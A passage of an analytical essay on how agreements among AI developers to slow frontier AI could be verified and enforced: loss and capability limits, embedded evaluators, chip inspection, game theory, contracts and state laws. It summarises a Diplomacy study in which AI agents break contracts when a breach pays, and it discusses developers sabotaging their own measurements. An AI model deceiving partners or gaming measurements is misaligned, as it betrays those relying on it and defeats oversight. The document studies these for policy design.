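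Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of data from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the nonprofit evaluator METR, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the recent one, so the whole drop could happen between the visits of an inspector who came twice a year.

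Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's post that show how much this omission matters. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
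|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous, and that developers could change the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model.

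Losses of different companies' models are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. The parties could, for instance, divide the total loss by the number of characters.

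Deliberate manipulation is harder to correct. In a comment on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a developer could probably raise its measured loss easily while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that a developer could do this by sabotaging its own results. A large penalty for crossing the limit would give the developer a reason to manipulate the measurement.

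### Limits on capability scores, research and releases

Capability scores include the effects of reinforcement learning, but they are imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

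Suppose an agreement allowed growth of up to twice the earlier rate. If inspectors reported every company whose estimated growth was above 1.5 times that rate, they would catch most breaches but also accuse many companies that had complied. A threshold of 2.8 would lead to few false accusations but miss many breaches. Changing the threshold raises or lowers *p* and *q* together, so only a more precise measurement can catch more breaches while reducing false accusations.

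A disagreement of this kind has already arisen over one of Anthropic's own thresholds. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two sides would have had much more to argue about if a large payment had depended on the result.

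Stein-Perlman argues that an agreement should limit AI research itself. If it limited only the models, developers would keep improving their methods while they waited, and a rival that stole those methods could end the slowdown. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic suggests tracking how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how the company divides up its compute. These measures are closer to what worries the developers, but only someone inside the company can check them. The parties could also disagree about how much of the work AI did when, for example, a researcher chooses a question and an agent designs and runs the experiment.

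Releases are the easiest for outsiders to see, since customers can tell when a company starts selling a new model. An agreement could require a delay between finishing a model and releasing it. But if the delay covered only public releases, the developer could use the model in the meantime to build its successor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Measuring most of these quantities requires access to a company's internal records. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Donations fund METR, although AI companies also give it access to their models and free tokens.

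Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR does not need Anthropic's approval to publish its conclusions. Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

The first large assessment under these arrangements took METR about eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.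 METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

That reason would apply to almost any agreement between rivals, because evidence that a company kept to its limits could also help its competitors catch up. The competitors would have to accept the evaluator's verdict without seeing all the evidence. A contract could make that verdict the test of whether a breach occurred. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different verdict.

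An agreement would need evaluators inside every company that signed it. OpenAI also promised in September to admit evaluators, and METR has already piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator working inside several rival companies could apply the same measure to each without showing any of them the others' data.

No common limit exists yet for these evaluators to check. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), said independent auditing would remain a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until the companies settle on and publish the measures they are committing to. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

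A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also send them away. An agreement could discourage this by treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this option, with nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent. Inspectors would almost never miss a refusal, so a much smaller penalty could deter it than would be needed for a breach that is easier to hide.

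### Checking chips and data centres between states

States are even less likely than companies to open their laboratories to a rival. Yonadav Shavit's influential paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes monitoring the chips used for training instead. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The owner would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would compare those records with snapshots from a sample of chips. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build a secret stock.

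Sampling makes inspection practical. If a state used 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who examined 300 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The same sample size would work for almost any large number of chips, but sampling from the register would miss chips that weren't listed in it.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that a state is using its declared computing power as it claims and that it has no large undeclared uses. The researchers propose six largely independent layers of verification for checking compliance with rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

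| Layer | How it could reveal a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity | Some technical problems remain unsolved, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysis probably requires separate computers that both sides trust |
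| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Suppose that each layer has the *p* of 0.25 and *q* of 0.05 used earlier, that their errors are independent and that one report is enough to trigger the penalty. The six layers together would catch 82% of breaches, and the smallest sufficient penalty would fall from 5 to about 1.8. But a state that had complied would be wrongly accused 26% of the time, so it would be safer to treat a single report as grounds for closer inspection, not a penalty. The calculation fails if one weakness defeats several layers, for example if the same untrustworthy supplier makes both the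 chips and the sensors.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines its visits to nuclear sites with records of declared material, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The environmental samples can pick up radioactive traces, but computing leaves no equivalent.

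Some of the methods could be tried out on export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares on-site inspections with remote video inspections, which intrude less once they are set up but give less assurance. It also proposes asking buyers at short notice to return particular chips, which a buyer could not do if it had secretly passed them on.

Finding a secret project is harder, because inspectors do not know where to look. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding secret projects and others for monitoring declared organisations, checking declared chips or limiting the spread of AI capabilities.

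Better algorithms will make secret projects easier to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 of them for 90 days. If new methods cut the compute needed for the same model to a hundredth, about 320 chips would be enough, well below the thousands that Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers to oversee.

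## Keeping an agreement when only the parties can punish a breach

An inspector's report changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. If no court or government will penalize a breach, the parties can still punish it by ending their cooperation. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it because of how the others would respond to a breach. Such agreements work best when the parties expect to keep dealing with one another and a cheat gains little before the others notice.

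### Retaliation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players with discount factor δ repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to −3. Both follow a rule called grim trigger, under which they cooperate until either player defects, and then defect for ever.

A player that keeps cooperating gets −1 in every round, for a total of −1/(1 − δ). A player that defects gets 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a total of −2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

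−1/(1 − δ) ≥ −2δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2

The factor δ can also include the chance that the game ends. If there is an 80% chance of another round and the players value its rewards at 90% of today's, δ is 0.72. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. When the language models in CoopEval played repeatedly, they fell well short of full cooperation on average.

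Now suppose a breach takes *k* rounds to notice. The defector gets 0 in each of those rounds and −2 from then on, for a total of −2δᵏ/(1 − δ). The condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1/2

| Rounds before the other player notices (*k*) | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The quantity δᵏ is today's value of a reward that arrives when the breach is discovered. A company that values next year's profits at 80% of this year's could therefore tolerate a delay of about three years before discovery. If there is also a 50% chance each year that the race ends, after which nobody can retaliate, the longest tolerable delay falls to about nine months.

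*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes two earlier results on delay. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proved that players who observe each other's moves late can still cooperate if they wait long enough before responding. Friedman and colleagues showed that when players can switch actions at any moment, faster reactions lead to more cooperation.

Under grim trigger, a single false alarm also ends cooperation permanently. If an inspector wrongly reports each cooperating player in 5% of rounds, the first false alarm comes after about ten rounds on average. A shorter punishment limits the damage. Two rounds of mutual defection reduce a defector's payoff by δ + δ², which outweighs its gain of 1 if δ is above 0.62. One round is never enough, because it reduces the payoff by only δ, which is less than 1.

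Carrying out the punishment is rational in one sense, because defecting is the best reply to a player that defects. But both players would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again, and a player that expects to be forgiven has less reason to comply.

### Broken contracts in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies breakable contracts in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Each player tries to own a majority of the provinces called supply centres. An army or fleet often needs support from another player's units to win a fight, so the players bargain before each turn. They then all move at once, and the rules don't oblige them to keep their promises.

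The researchers took agents that had learned to play without communicating and let them agree on contracts that bound their actions for the next turn. In one version, two agents could make peace, which ruled out moves against each other's units and supply centres. In the other, they agreed on the exact move of every unit. To find such a deal, an agent simulated the next turn under many possible contracts and looked for one with a high product of the two sides' gains, the criterion used in the Nash bargaining solution. A lopsided deal scores badly on this measure, and the other side would probably reject it.

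When the software enforced the contracts, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents if they agreed on exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often if they could only make peace. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could negotiate.

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator made agreements, then chose its moves as if it had made none. A Conditional Deviator chose its best move assuming its partner would keep the agreement. Both beat agents that always complied, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as those agents.

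Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refused all further deals with an agent that had broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents went further, choosing moves for the rest of the game to maximise their own chance of winning minus the offender's. Refusing deals greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, a Conditional Deviator won much less often than they did.

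A more sophisticated agent, the Learned Deviator, could still benefit slightly from cheating. It kept its contracts until a breach offered a large immediate gain and its partners were poorly placed to retaliate. The researchers tuned the thresholds for both conditions in games against six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games for each setting.

| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Peace contracts | Exact moves |
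|---|---|---|
| Advantage in win rate | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Share of contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |

The agent won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, far more than the one in seven that equally matched players would average. However, it chose to break contracts when its opponents were weak, so it might have won many of those games anyway.

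The Sanctioning Agents are close to an equilibrium but not in one. An agent that attacks an offender lowers its own chance of winning, and players that stay out of the fight benefit too. An agent that went on learning might therefore stop punishing, or start breaking contracts itself. The repeated prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because a player punishes by defecting, which is its best reply to a defector anyway. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing many games against the same opponents, keeping track of reputations or adding something like a court might make cooperation more stable.

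The experiment's design also made punishment easier. Every move became public immediately and each contract covered a single turn, so a victim always knew right away who had cheated it.

### Voluntary commitments in a simulated AI race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* whether sanctions for broken promises could make an AI race safer. In their model, two developers race for about 100 rounds. Safe development costs 1 per round and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe development costs nothing and proceeds at 1.5. The developers share a small income each round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that ignores safety throughout loses everything with probability *p*.

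The prize matters far more than the income. Spread over the rounds of the race, it gives two safe developers 50 a round each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so each expects 75(1 − *p*), which is more than a safe pair gets only if *p* is below one third. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one doesn't split the prize, so it expects 150(1 − *p*) and gains by cheating as long as *p* is below two thirds. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between one third and two thirds.

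When *p* is above two thirds, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a developer does best to choose safety if the other does. But developers that copy whichever strategy earns more still tend to end up unsafe until *p* reaches about 78%. Han and colleagues call the range from one third to 78% the dilemma zone.

The researchers add a stage in which the two developers can agree to be safe. If one then breaks the agreement, the other can slow it down, but this also slows the punisher. A developer can sign and comply, with or without punishing cheats; sign and cheat; or refuse to sign and be either safe or unsafe. Those that sign in good faith race if their partner refuses to sign. They simulate 100 developers that tend to copy more successful ones and occasionally try another strategy.

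When a punisher lost 0.3 of its speed and the cheat lost 1, developers that signed and punished cheats became the most common type in the lower part of the dilemma zone. When both lost 1, some developers that signed and cheated survived, but there was still less unsafe development with commitments than with punishment without a prior agreement. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without signing anything.

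At risks below one third, most developers refused to sign and raced. Han and colleagues count this as a success because both developers do better by racing at those risks. When they removed the commitment stage and allowed punishment of all unsafe development, sanctions that set the punisher back little and the target a lot suppressed racing at those risks too. They call this over-regulation. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, although a weaker sanction left more unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone.

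The case against over-regulation depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Under that assumption, a race with a 30% chance of disaster can count as good for society. If a disaster also harmed rivals and the public, safety would be the better outcome even at much lower risks. The model's sanction is also unusually strong. It slows a cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer, and AI companies have no comparable way to slow a rival.

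### Few parties, but hidden progress

Few companies lead frontier AI, which favours self-enforcement. The September calls for a slower pace came from what Berkowitz describes as the four biggest laboratories. Members of a small group can watch each other more closely and are less likely to leave punishment to someone else. But if the punishment is a return to racing, it also harms members that complied. The group that matters may also be larger than four, since in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) referred to "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI.

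Slow detection does more harm in an AI race than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a cheat stops gaining once the other player responds. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The threat to race forever can sustain a safe pace if and only if both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, provided that each firm sees the other's progress immediately and the risk is not so high that racing would be irrational even without the threat.

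The condition is stricter if progress stays hidden until a model's release. Suppose a firm that develops safely advances at half of full speed, and progress stays hidden for six months. A firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and keeps it after its rival starts racing too.

How long a delay the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. For example, suppose a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate of 60% a year, its rival's lowers them at 40% a year, and both discount future profits at 30% a year. With safety at half of full speed, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

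| Yearly rate of disaster while ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | 3 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | 35 months |
| 30% or more | Any |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on what firms believe about the danger. Two firms that put the rate at 9% would race no matter how well they could observe each other. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every delay, even where pacing is possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, which would help most in the middle of the table.

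A firm may also need to know quickly that its rival has complied. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer a joint pause but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this remark and model firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each would prefer to stop after confirming that the other has. If that news travels slowly enough, both may race for ever even though both would rather stop. If they also doubt each other's rationality, speeding up the news a little can make matters worse, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

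### The last round and the cost of retaliating

Retaliation deters a breach only if there are later rounds in which to carry it out. If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

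A party can also bring about the last round by cheating. With a δ of 0.9, a defector who faces permanent retaliation loses δ/(1 − δ), or 9, in future cooperation. That loss easily deters a breach worth 1 but not one worth 10. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy waited for such an opening and typically broke its agreement about four fifths of the way through the game. AI developers may see a similar opening if AI systems begin to build their successors, since a small lead could then grow too fast for anyone to respond. Amodei wrote in September that AI systems across the industry were already starting to build their successors.

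A long pause can make a secret breach easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that freeze their AI capabilities while their computing power keeps growing. In the main example, if the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the leader. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and only 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap had not changed. Inspections that take up to ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

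Even a country that discovers a breach in time may not want to retaliate, because resuming the race adds to the danger. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do. The country that kept its word gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes racing and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to retaliate is credible. But if the risk when both race were above 53%, with everything else unchanged, that country would do better to wait. The game would then resemble Chicken, and a country that cheated could expect the other to give way.

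In Fudenberg and Koh's table, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, which seems to conflict with Gan's example. The two models differ in how much danger a lone racer creates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the more advanced firm alone determines the risk, so at high enough risk a firm would keep to a safe pace even if nobody threatened to retaliate. In Gan's example, a lone racer faces half the risk of a two-sided race and may win control of the technology, so cheating remains tempting.

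Developers could choose a milder response, as the Binary Negotiators did, and stop sharing safety research with the offender or helping it in other ways. This would add little danger and harm the others less than a race would. But a company that had already gained a decisive lead would lose little from it.

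## Finding an enforcer for an agreement between AI developers

If retaliation is too slow or too dangerous, the developers need someone else to penalize a breach. AI companies have no equivalent of the software that enforced contracts in the simulations, but several institutions could provide some of the enforcement.

| Enforcer | What it can observe | What it can impose | Who sets it in motion |
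|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Evidence from the parties, including internal documents once a suit is under way | Damages and injunctions | A party to the contract |
| Escrow agent or bank | The documents it receives | Loss of a deposit | Whoever the contract names, such as an evaluator |
| Smart contract | Data that someone enters | Loss of digital money locked in advance | Whoever reports the facts |
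| Cloud company | How many chips a customer uses, and for how long | Loss of computing power | The cloud company, or someone its contract names |
| Insurer | What its client discloses, and its own inspections | Higher premiums or loss of cover | The insurer |
| State government | The reports and audits that a statute requires | So far, mainly fines | The attorney general |

### Suing for breach of contract

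Developers could put their agreement into an ordinary contract and sue anyone who broke it. A company needs some evidence of a breach to sue, but in an American court it can then demand the other side's internal documents and question its staff under oath. A full case can take years, though, and a lead gained by cheating may be secure by then.

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, which compensate the other party for its loss. A developer would struggle to prove how much profit it lost because a rival trained a forbidden model, so the parties would want to agree on the sum in advance. American courts generally enforce the agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the expected or actual loss. If it is much larger and serves only to deter, they treat it as an unenforceable penalty.

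That rule could prohibit the payments a formal contract needs. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to −3, a player that defects gains 1 and costs the other player 2. Agreed damages of 2 would match the loss and deter defection if every breach were detected. But with an inspector that catches 25% of breaches and wrongly reports 5% of compliant players, the payment has to be at least 5 to deter defection, which is two and a half times the loss. The danger to the public would not help justify the higher figure, because the court looks at the loss to the other party.

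English courts have been more flexible since 2015. They strike down a clause only if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in seeing the contract kept. Developers could argue that avoiding a dangerous race is such an interest, but the argument is untested.

A court can also order a company to stop breaching the agreement. Judges usually grant an injunction only where money would be an inadequate remedy, which is easier to argue if a breach could give the company a permanent lead. They can issue a temporary order within days and can fine or jail people who defy it, so the deterrent does not depend on the size of the agreed damages. Injunctions work best for clear prohibitions, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. Judges are reluctant to give orders they would have to keep supervising, such as an order to test models adequately.

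None of these remedies is available if the contract is illegal. American courts will not order a company to keep a promise that antitrust law forbids, and antitrust law may forbid a promise to slow down alongside rivals. Outsiders also cannot sue over a breach unless the contract gives them that right. Without it, nobody else can bring a case if all the developers would rather overlook a breach and go back to racing.

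### Money deposited in advance

Each developer could deposit money with an escrow agent, which would pay it out if an agreed evaluator certified a breach. The developer could not then refuse to pay. Developers could instead use standby letters of credit, under which a bank must pay when it receives the specified documents, even if the parties are still arguing about what happened. With either arrangement, payment could take days instead of years, but it would depend almost entirely on the evaluator's certificate.

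Large deposits are expensive. If a company could earn 15% a year by investing in its own business but only 4% in escrow, a $1 billion deposit costs it $110 million a year even if it never breaks the agreement. A court might also order a forfeited deposit returned if it regarded the forfeiture as a penalty in another form.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can alter it. The program can hold digital money and pay it out under a fixed rule. If the developers give nobody the power to change the program, neither they nor an escrow agent can stop the payment. However, the program cannot detect whether a company trained a forbidden model. Somebody has to report that, and a false report would also trigger the payment.

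Requiring two out of three evaluators to agree would reduce this risk. Suppose that each evaluator catches 80% of breaches and wrongly reports 5% of compliant companies, and that their errors are independent. A company that cheated would lose its deposit about 90% of the time, and one that complied would lose it less than 1% of the time.

A smart contract, like an escrow agent, can take only the money that the parties have handed over, so it will not deter a breach worth much more than the deposit. The agreement is also still subject to the law, so a judge who found the payment unlawful could order the recipient to give it back.

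### Cloud companies, chip makers and insurers

Losing access to computing power would hurt a developer much sooner than losing a lawsuit. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents, so it would notice a customer using 32,000 of them for 90 days, but it might not be able to tell whether the customer was training a new model or running existing ones for users. Developers could agree to rent only from cloud companies that promise to suspend a customer when an evaluator reports a breach. Chip makers have less power because they can refuse new orders but cannot take back chips they have already sold.

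Suppliers also have reasons not to suspend a developer. They would lose a large customer, and some own shares in the developers they supply. Google sells cloud computing and builds its own models, so it might profit from suspending a rival. No outside cloud company could suspend Google. Governments could use other means to restrain companies that own their data centres. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, mentions regulation that limits AI companies' access to electricity, water and other resources.

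An insurer could help enforce a safety agreement by charging a developer more for breaking it, or by refusing to insure that developer. Insurers can demand information before they sell a policy, and they lose money if they overlook a danger. If a developer paid $50 million a year for liability insurance, a 20% surcharge would cost it $10 million. But a developer can go without insurance unless its customers or the law require it, and the worst disasters could cost more than any insurer could pay. An insurer also has little reason to care about the pace of research in itself, because a developer that secretly trained a forbidden model would cost it nothing unless the model caused damage.

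### The coordinated pausing scheme

The choice of enforcer matters a great deal in the coordinated pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers it the most developed proposal for a pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
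3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and a developer that continues faces only public pressure. Such pressure has a poor record. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, but no developer paused.

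Under a pausing agreement, developers promise one another to stop, so if the contract was lawful, they could sue a rival that broke its promise.

A mutual auditor would instead sign a separate contract with each developer, run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend under antitrust law than a direct agreement. But the contracts could be harder to enforce through damages, because the auditor would lose very little from a breach. They could give the other developers a right to sue, but that would recreate the direct commitments between rivals that the separate contracts avoid.

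Developers would not need an agreement if the law required them to test their models and pause when one failed. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term.

The third step makes false alarms more harmful, because one failed test stops several companies. If five developers each test a model every three months, and a safe model has a 2% chance of failing each test, there is a 33% chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year. Developers would also have a reason to insist that their models were not similar to the one that failed. But a developer would have less reason to hide a bad result if its rivals had to stop too.

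### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois make some of AI developers' own promises enforceable, though none of the three requires developers to pause. California's law is SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York rewrote its RAISE Act with *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which the governor signed on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The three laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template".

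All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained or started training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework explains how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Under the laws, the company chooses the thresholds but can face a fine for breaking its own framework.

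| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
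| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Rule for changing a framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |

Large developers must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. They can also be fined for false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

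Kaplan's statement about Anthropic's training runs implies that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, if the company counts operations the way the laws do. Developers do not have to publish risk summaries for models below the threshold or report critical safety incidents involving them. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

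Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but checks only whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. The developer may redact the audit report before it goes to the attorney general, who decides whether to sue.

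New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers little more than the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees the company owes.

### Fines compared with the gain from a breach

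A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If breaking its framework raised the chance of a $1 million fine by 20 percentage points, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than $200,000 to the company, or about three and a half hours of revenue.

Larger developers have far more to gain. Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The highest fine in the three laws is $3 million, one ten-millionth of that.

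California legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, which was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even $30 million would be only 6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A company may worry more that a lawsuit could damage its reputation and expose internal documents than about the fine itself.

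Developers could still use these laws to support a joint slowdown. If each wrote the same limit into its framework, an attorney general could sue any company that exceeded it. But any developer could drop the limit without approval or advance notice, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Changing a contract normally requires the other parties' consent, so a contract would protect the limit better, even though the developers would have to enforce it themselves.

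### Whether developers should wait for the government

Some people think developers can start safety work without new legislation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. In September, Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for them or for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

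Amodei wrote in November that competition for staff also puts pressure on companies. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice. This could help spread practices that job candidates can see, such as admitting outside evaluators, but it would do much less to stop a company from secretly exceeding a limit on training.

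Others object to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf argues that regulation changes what companies find profitable, and that the present race between a handful of lightly regulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He also points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to slow the race, is winning it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone.

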